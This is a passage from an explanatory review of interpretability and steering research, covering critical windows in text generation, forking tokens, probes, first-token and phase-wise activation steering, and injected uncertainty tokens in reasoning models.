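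The adaptive schedule most clearly benefited MDLM, which kept almost the same control with much lower perplexity. In SEDD and LLaDA, it improved fluency but reduced control by 9 to 10 points. LLaDA's perplexity is a poor measure of fluency, because strong steering made the model repeat itself and repetitive text is easy to predict.

The DREAM result shows that steering within a window can be enough, since the adaptive schedule steered only during the last quarter of the run and still reached 98.8 per cent. However, fluency fell from 3.75 to 2.21. When Zhou and colleagues steered several attributes of DREAM at once, the adaptive schedule had the lowest fluency of the three schedules, at 1.34 against 1.69 for uniform steering.

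Comparing methods at equal control separates the effect of the schedule from that of steering strength. In that comparison, the adaptive schedule gave better text than uniform steering in 82.2 per cent of cases and better text than the on/off window in 71.5 per cent. But at equal quality, it gave more control than uniform steering in only 46.7 per cent of cases and more than the window in only 47.5 per cent. Both findings can be true if control levels off as steering gets stronger, because further strength then damages the text without adding control.

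Zhou and colleagues also report that at equal α the adaptive schedule matched or beat the quality of uniform steering in 97.5 per cent of cases. This is weaker evidence because the adaptive schedule steers less, which would usually do less damage whatever the timing. Its strength never exceeds α, and for MDLM's topic profile it averages only 18 per cent of α over the run.

The main comparisons also lack a schedule that concentrates the same amount of steering at the wrong time. The on/off window covers the period in which the attribute emerges, and uniform steering covers the whole generation process. Reversing each schedule in time would move its peak while keeping its dose and shape. If the reversed schedules worked as well, the benefit would come only from concentrating the steering, not from when it was applied.

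Whatever the answer to this question, the adaptive schedule has the practical advantage of depending less on tuning α for each task. When Zhou and colleagues used a single α for all seven steering tasks instead of the best α for each, the adaptive schedule lost 0.2 to 1.2 points of control on average, depending on the model, while uniform steering lost 1.4 to 9.2 points.

### Critical windows in text written from left to right

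In an autoregressive model, the text so far is like the noisy image. Removing the last t tokens corresponds to adding noise, and generating a new ending to denoising. The noise-and-return test and the cloning test are the same experiment for these models, because removing tokens involves no randomness.

Li and colleagues prove a theorem that covers both kinds of generator. Consider stories about black cats, which belong to the larger group of cat stories, and suppose all the other stories are about dogs. Cut the last t tokens from a black-cat story and let the model finish it. The theorem concerns cuts that satisfy two conditions:

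- The cut is long enough that shortened black-cat stories are within ε of shortened cat stories in general.
- The cut is short enough that shortened cat stories and shortened dog stories are at least 1 − ε² apart.

Distance here is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. When both conditions hold, the finished stories follow the distribution of cat stories to within

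ε (1 + max(1, W)/√2)

where W is the ratio of dog stories to cat stories. The critical window for "black" is the stretch of text in which the story goes from being any cat story to being recognisably one about a black cat.

The proof follows the same two steps as Li and Chen's earlier proof for diffusion models, but the new bound has no factor that grows with dimension and requires no assumption about the shape of each group. The bound also applies to the model's own output, so the model does not have to match its training data.

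The bound is still loose for rare outcomes. With ε = 0.1 and equally common groups, the error is at most 0.17. If only one story in a hundred is about a cat, W is 99 and ε must fall to about 0.0014 to guarantee an error of at most 0.1.

Features also settle in a different order in text than in images, where differences that affect much of the picture settle first. In text written from left to right, a feature settles where the words that reveal it appear, even if it is a trivial detail. Li and colleagues show that decisions can happen in any order, depending on the order in which positions are hidden. Decisions can also be gradual, as in their example of problem solving as a random walk. A strong solver steps towards the right answer with probability ½ + Δ, and a weak one with probability ½ − Δ. Building up as much evidence as there is at s = 1 in the two-point model takes about 25 steps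 when Δ = 0.1 and about 100 when Δ = 0.05.

### Sudden jumps in worked answers

To check the theory, Li and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, fill in five blanks, choosing between two options for each, such as "Pirate" or "Ninja". They cut the completed answers at different points, let the model continue, and checked whether it repeated its original choices. The probability of repeating them jumped exactly where each chosen word began. This confirms that the measurement works, but the answer format left no other place for the choices to appear.

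The results for worked answers are less predictable. Li and colleagues tested three models on 400 questions from each of seven mathematics and reasoning datasets. They cut each answer at a series of points and generated 100 new endings from each point. They counted a critical window wherever the probability of the original final answer rose by more than 50 percentage points between neighbouring cuts. Most answers to MATH, a set of competition problems, had no such window. Windows appeared in 42.2 per cent of answers from Llama, 30.2 per cent from Phi-3 and 16.6 per cent from Qwen-2.5.

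For every model and question set, answers with a critical window were correct less often, by between 3 and 73 percentage points. Li and colleagues connect the windows with mistakes in reasoning, but part of this gap follows from the definition. Suppose a model solves a problem in 90 per cent of its attempts. The final answer of a correct attempt then starts with a 90 per cent chance, which cannot jump by 50 points unless it first falls. In a wrong attempt, the chance of the final answer starts at 10 per cent or less and has to rise to 100 per cent. Large jumps will therefore be more common in wrong answers even if right and wrong answers develop equally suddenly. A fairer test would compare right and wrong answers that were equally likely at the start.

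One of Li and colleagues' examples, from Phi-3, does contain a clear mistake. The problem describes an arithmetic sequence whose first term equals the third minus the second and whose fourth term is 8. The model writes the third term as the second plus twice the common difference, instead of adding the difference once, and answers 16/5 instead of 2. Li and colleagues say the critical window is where the correct formula first appears, which is hard to reconcile with this wrong answer.

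### Finding the forks

A jump between two cuts does not show which token caused it, or what would have happened with another token. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) introduced a finer test. The test starts from one complete answer, called the base path. At each token, the researchers substitute the model's other probable tokens and sample many new endings after each. A forking token is one whose choice greatly changes the distribution of final outcomes.

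For example, suppose a solution reaches a point where the model writes "add" with probability 0.6 and "multiply" with probability 0.4. After "add", 95 per cent of endings give the answer 12, and after "multiply" only 10 per cent do. Before the choice, the probability of 12 is

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.61

Writing "add" raises it from 61 to 95 per cent. The words "so" and "therefore", by contrast, might be equally likely and still lead to the same answers. This makes uncertainty about the next token a poor substitute for testing how each token affects the answers.

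The test requires a lot of computation. A 200-token answer, with three alternatives at each token and 30 endings for each alternative, requires 18,000 partial answers. The researchers applied the test to GPT-3.5 and found forking tokens. They also found that the model's uncertainty changed much more erratically than its confident final answers would suggest.

An edit to a model's activations can change a solution by changing a single token. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) studies a direction in a model's activations that favours words that are common in general. Weakening it in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct changed one token in the model's answer to each of three arithmetic problems, and a different solution followed. In one, the original model wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then left the host of the birthday party out of the count. The edited model wrote "invited" instead of the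 comma, included the host and reached the correct answer. In all three problems, the new token was already the original model's second or third choice, so the edit only had to change the ranking. The paper presents these cases as illustrations, and three chosen examples cannot show how often such an edit would help.

### Is a model easier to steer when its answer is uncertain?

In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested whether forks are also good places to steer. They used forking-path analysis to estimate the distribution of outcomes at each token of a worked answer. They then calculated a steering vector, the difference between the average activations for two outcomes, and added it to the model's activations. They found a clear correlation between how uncertain the model was at a token and how easily they could steer it there.

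The two-point model predicts such a correlation even if a push has the same strength everywhere. For example, a push that adds 1 to the log-odds of the target answer raises its probability from 50 to 73 per cent, but from 5 to only about 12 per cent. An undecided run gains more probability from the same push, even if forking tokens have no special property. To test for such a property, researchers could compare changes in log-odds instead of changes in probability.

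Either way, steering works better before the outcome is settled, but it is hard to tell whether the outcome is still open without generating thousands of endings. Zur and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple formulas applied to the model's activations, to predict the distribution of outcomes directly. A reliable probe would serve the same purpose as the signals from a single run in image models, and would need much less computation than forking-path analysis.

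He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* that such probes need careful testing. They trained probes to predict from an early point in a solution whether the final answer would be correct. On a set of logic puzzles, the probes ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one 72 per cent of the time when the two came from different questions, but only 52 per cent of the time, almost chance, when both came from the same question. The probes had mostly learned which questions were easy. An early prediction of success may therefore show that nearly every attempt at a question succeeds, without showing that anything in this attempt has settled.

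### Steering the first word

The same group had earlier tested how quickly the opportunity to steer passes. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) prompted models either for the answer alone or for step-by-step reasoning. They used sparse autoencoders to look for directions whose activation at the first generated token differed between the two kinds of prompt. They then strengthened one or a few of these directions at that token, using the answer-only prompts.

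On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Llama-3.1-8B answered 24.5 per cent correctly without steering and 73.3 per cent with it. Prompting the model to reason step by step gave 79.3 per cent. Steering increased the average length of an answer from 17 to 83 tokens. In one example, the most likely first tokens without steering were numbers and a dollar sign, while the most likely with steering was "Let", as in "Let us first work out".

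To test the effect of delay, He and colleagues steered the model at a single later token. With one direction, the benefit fell sharply after the first token and almost disappeared, while with ten directions it faded more gradually. Earlier steering was better in both cases, but the test covered one model and one set of problems. The design also favoured early steering, because the researchers chose the directions by their activation at the first token. In addition, some unsteered answers were only about three tokens long, so later steering could come after the model had written the answer or stopped.

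The result is still good evidence of a deadline. A model that has started to write "16" has little opportunity to reason first, while one that has written "Let" will probably go on to explain. A simple control would be to supply the word "Let" without changing the activations. If accuracy rose by the same amount, the first word would account for the whole effect.

This kind of steering also changes how a model answers more than the answer itself. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, steering made Llama's answers much longer but barely changed its accuracy, which was 28.7 per cent without steering and 28.2 per cent with it. Among step-by-step solutions to GSM8K, the activation of the main direction was almost uncorrelated with whether the answer was correct.

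### Steering phase by phase

In *Rethinking Reasoning Paths*, He and colleagues compared steering at different stages of a solution. They aligned solutions by relative progress because the second step of one may still restate the problem while the second step of another contains the main calculation. They generated 32 solutions to each question and divided each solution into phases. For every phase, they learned a direction that separates correct from incorrect solutions to the same question.

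During generation, they calculate a score s along the direction for the current phase and compare it with τ, the lower quartile of the scores of correct solutions at that phase. They then add the direction with strength

λ = min(λ_max, α × max(0, τ − s))

A solution that scores above τ is not steered. One schedule steers only during a single phase. The progressive schedule steers throughout and changes the steering direction as the solution moves from phase to phase. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Llama-3.1-8B.

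| Steering | GSM8K | MATH | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3 | 42.0 | 74.6 |
| Phase 1 only | 83.3 | 47.3 | 76.0 |
| Phase 2 only | 82.6 | 44.7 | 70.6 |
| Phase 3 only | 80.0 | 42.0 | 69.3 |
| Phase 4 only | 79.3 | 42.7 | 76.0 |
| Phase 5 only | 79.3 | 42.0 | 72.0 |
| Progressive | 84.6 | 47.3 | 76.0 |

Steering in the first phase alone gave almost all the benefit of the progressive schedule. The published percentages are consistent with test sets of 150 questions each for GSM8K and MATH and 75 for the logic puzzles, so the progressive schedule solved only two more GSM8K problems than steering in phase 1. On MATH and the logic puzzles, the two methods had the same accuracy and changed the same share of answers from wrong to right and from right to wrong, so steering in the later phases added no measurable benefit.

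In phase 1, steering corrected 10 wrong answers on GSM8K and made 4 right ones wrong. On MATH it corrected 11 and made 3 wrong. Neither result is conclusive alone, but a combined split as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur by chance only about 1 time in 80. On the logic puzzles, steering corrected 11 answers and made 10 wrong, so the answers were sensitive to steering but steering did not reliably improve them.

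Steering worked better in earlier phases, although the scores separated correct from incorrect solutions better in later ones. He and colleagues explain that late states are easy to classify because they are close to the answer, while early steering affects more of the text. In image models, too, the best time to predict the outcome can differ from the best time to change it by adding noise.

The comparison does not keep the amount of steering equal across phases. The steering strength depends on how far each solution falls below τ, and phases can differ in length, so the later phases may have received less steering. Relative progress is also hard to use in practice because it depends on the length of the finished solution, which a program has to estimate or learn from a first run. Diffusion models avoid this problem because the noise level at each step is known in advance.

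### When a written answer is not a commitment

An autoregressive model never changes a token once it is written, and neither does the exact reverse of a masking process. A noisy image, by contrast, can change everywhere until the last step. Text generation might therefore seem to fix its outcome more firmly than image generation, with each token permanently ruling out some outcomes.

But the final answer can still change after the model has written an earlier one, even though the earlier answer stays in the text. A reasoning model can write "the answer is 12", add "wait", find a mistake and finish with 15. Li and colleagues allow for this in their plots by highlighting answers whose probability rises by 50 percentage points in one step and never falls by 30.

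Defining commitment by the probability of the final answer removes most of the difficulty. If a program samples its tokens in the ordinary way, the current probability of an answer equals the average of its possible probabilities after the next token, weighted by how likely each token is. Once 95 per cent of endings agree on an answer, that share can later fall to 50 per cent or below in at most a tenth of runs, because more frequent falls would mean that fewer than 95 per cent of endings had agreed. The same limit applies to an exact stochastic image sampler. A model that often reverses its first written answer had therefore not committed to that answer when it wrote it, and sampling new endings from that point would show this.

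The limit no longer holds once someone intervenes. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) tests what happens when a text already contains a mistake. The researchers chose problems that a model had solved in some attempts and failed in others. They cut a solution just after a chosen step and added either a confidence rating of 95, 50 or 10 per cent or the sentence "Wait, I think Step k* contains an error", where k* is the step's number. Four models then wrote a total of 27,568 continuations. The models responded to the added signs of doubt, but the confidence ratings they wrote unprompted rarely reflected their errors.

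A few added words can therefore influence what follows a mistake without deleting it. In an image, changing a settled choice usually requires adding noise, which removes some detail. However, the models in this experiment had already solved each problem at least once, so they were capable of producing a correct solution. The same words might help much less with a model that gives the same wrong answer every time.
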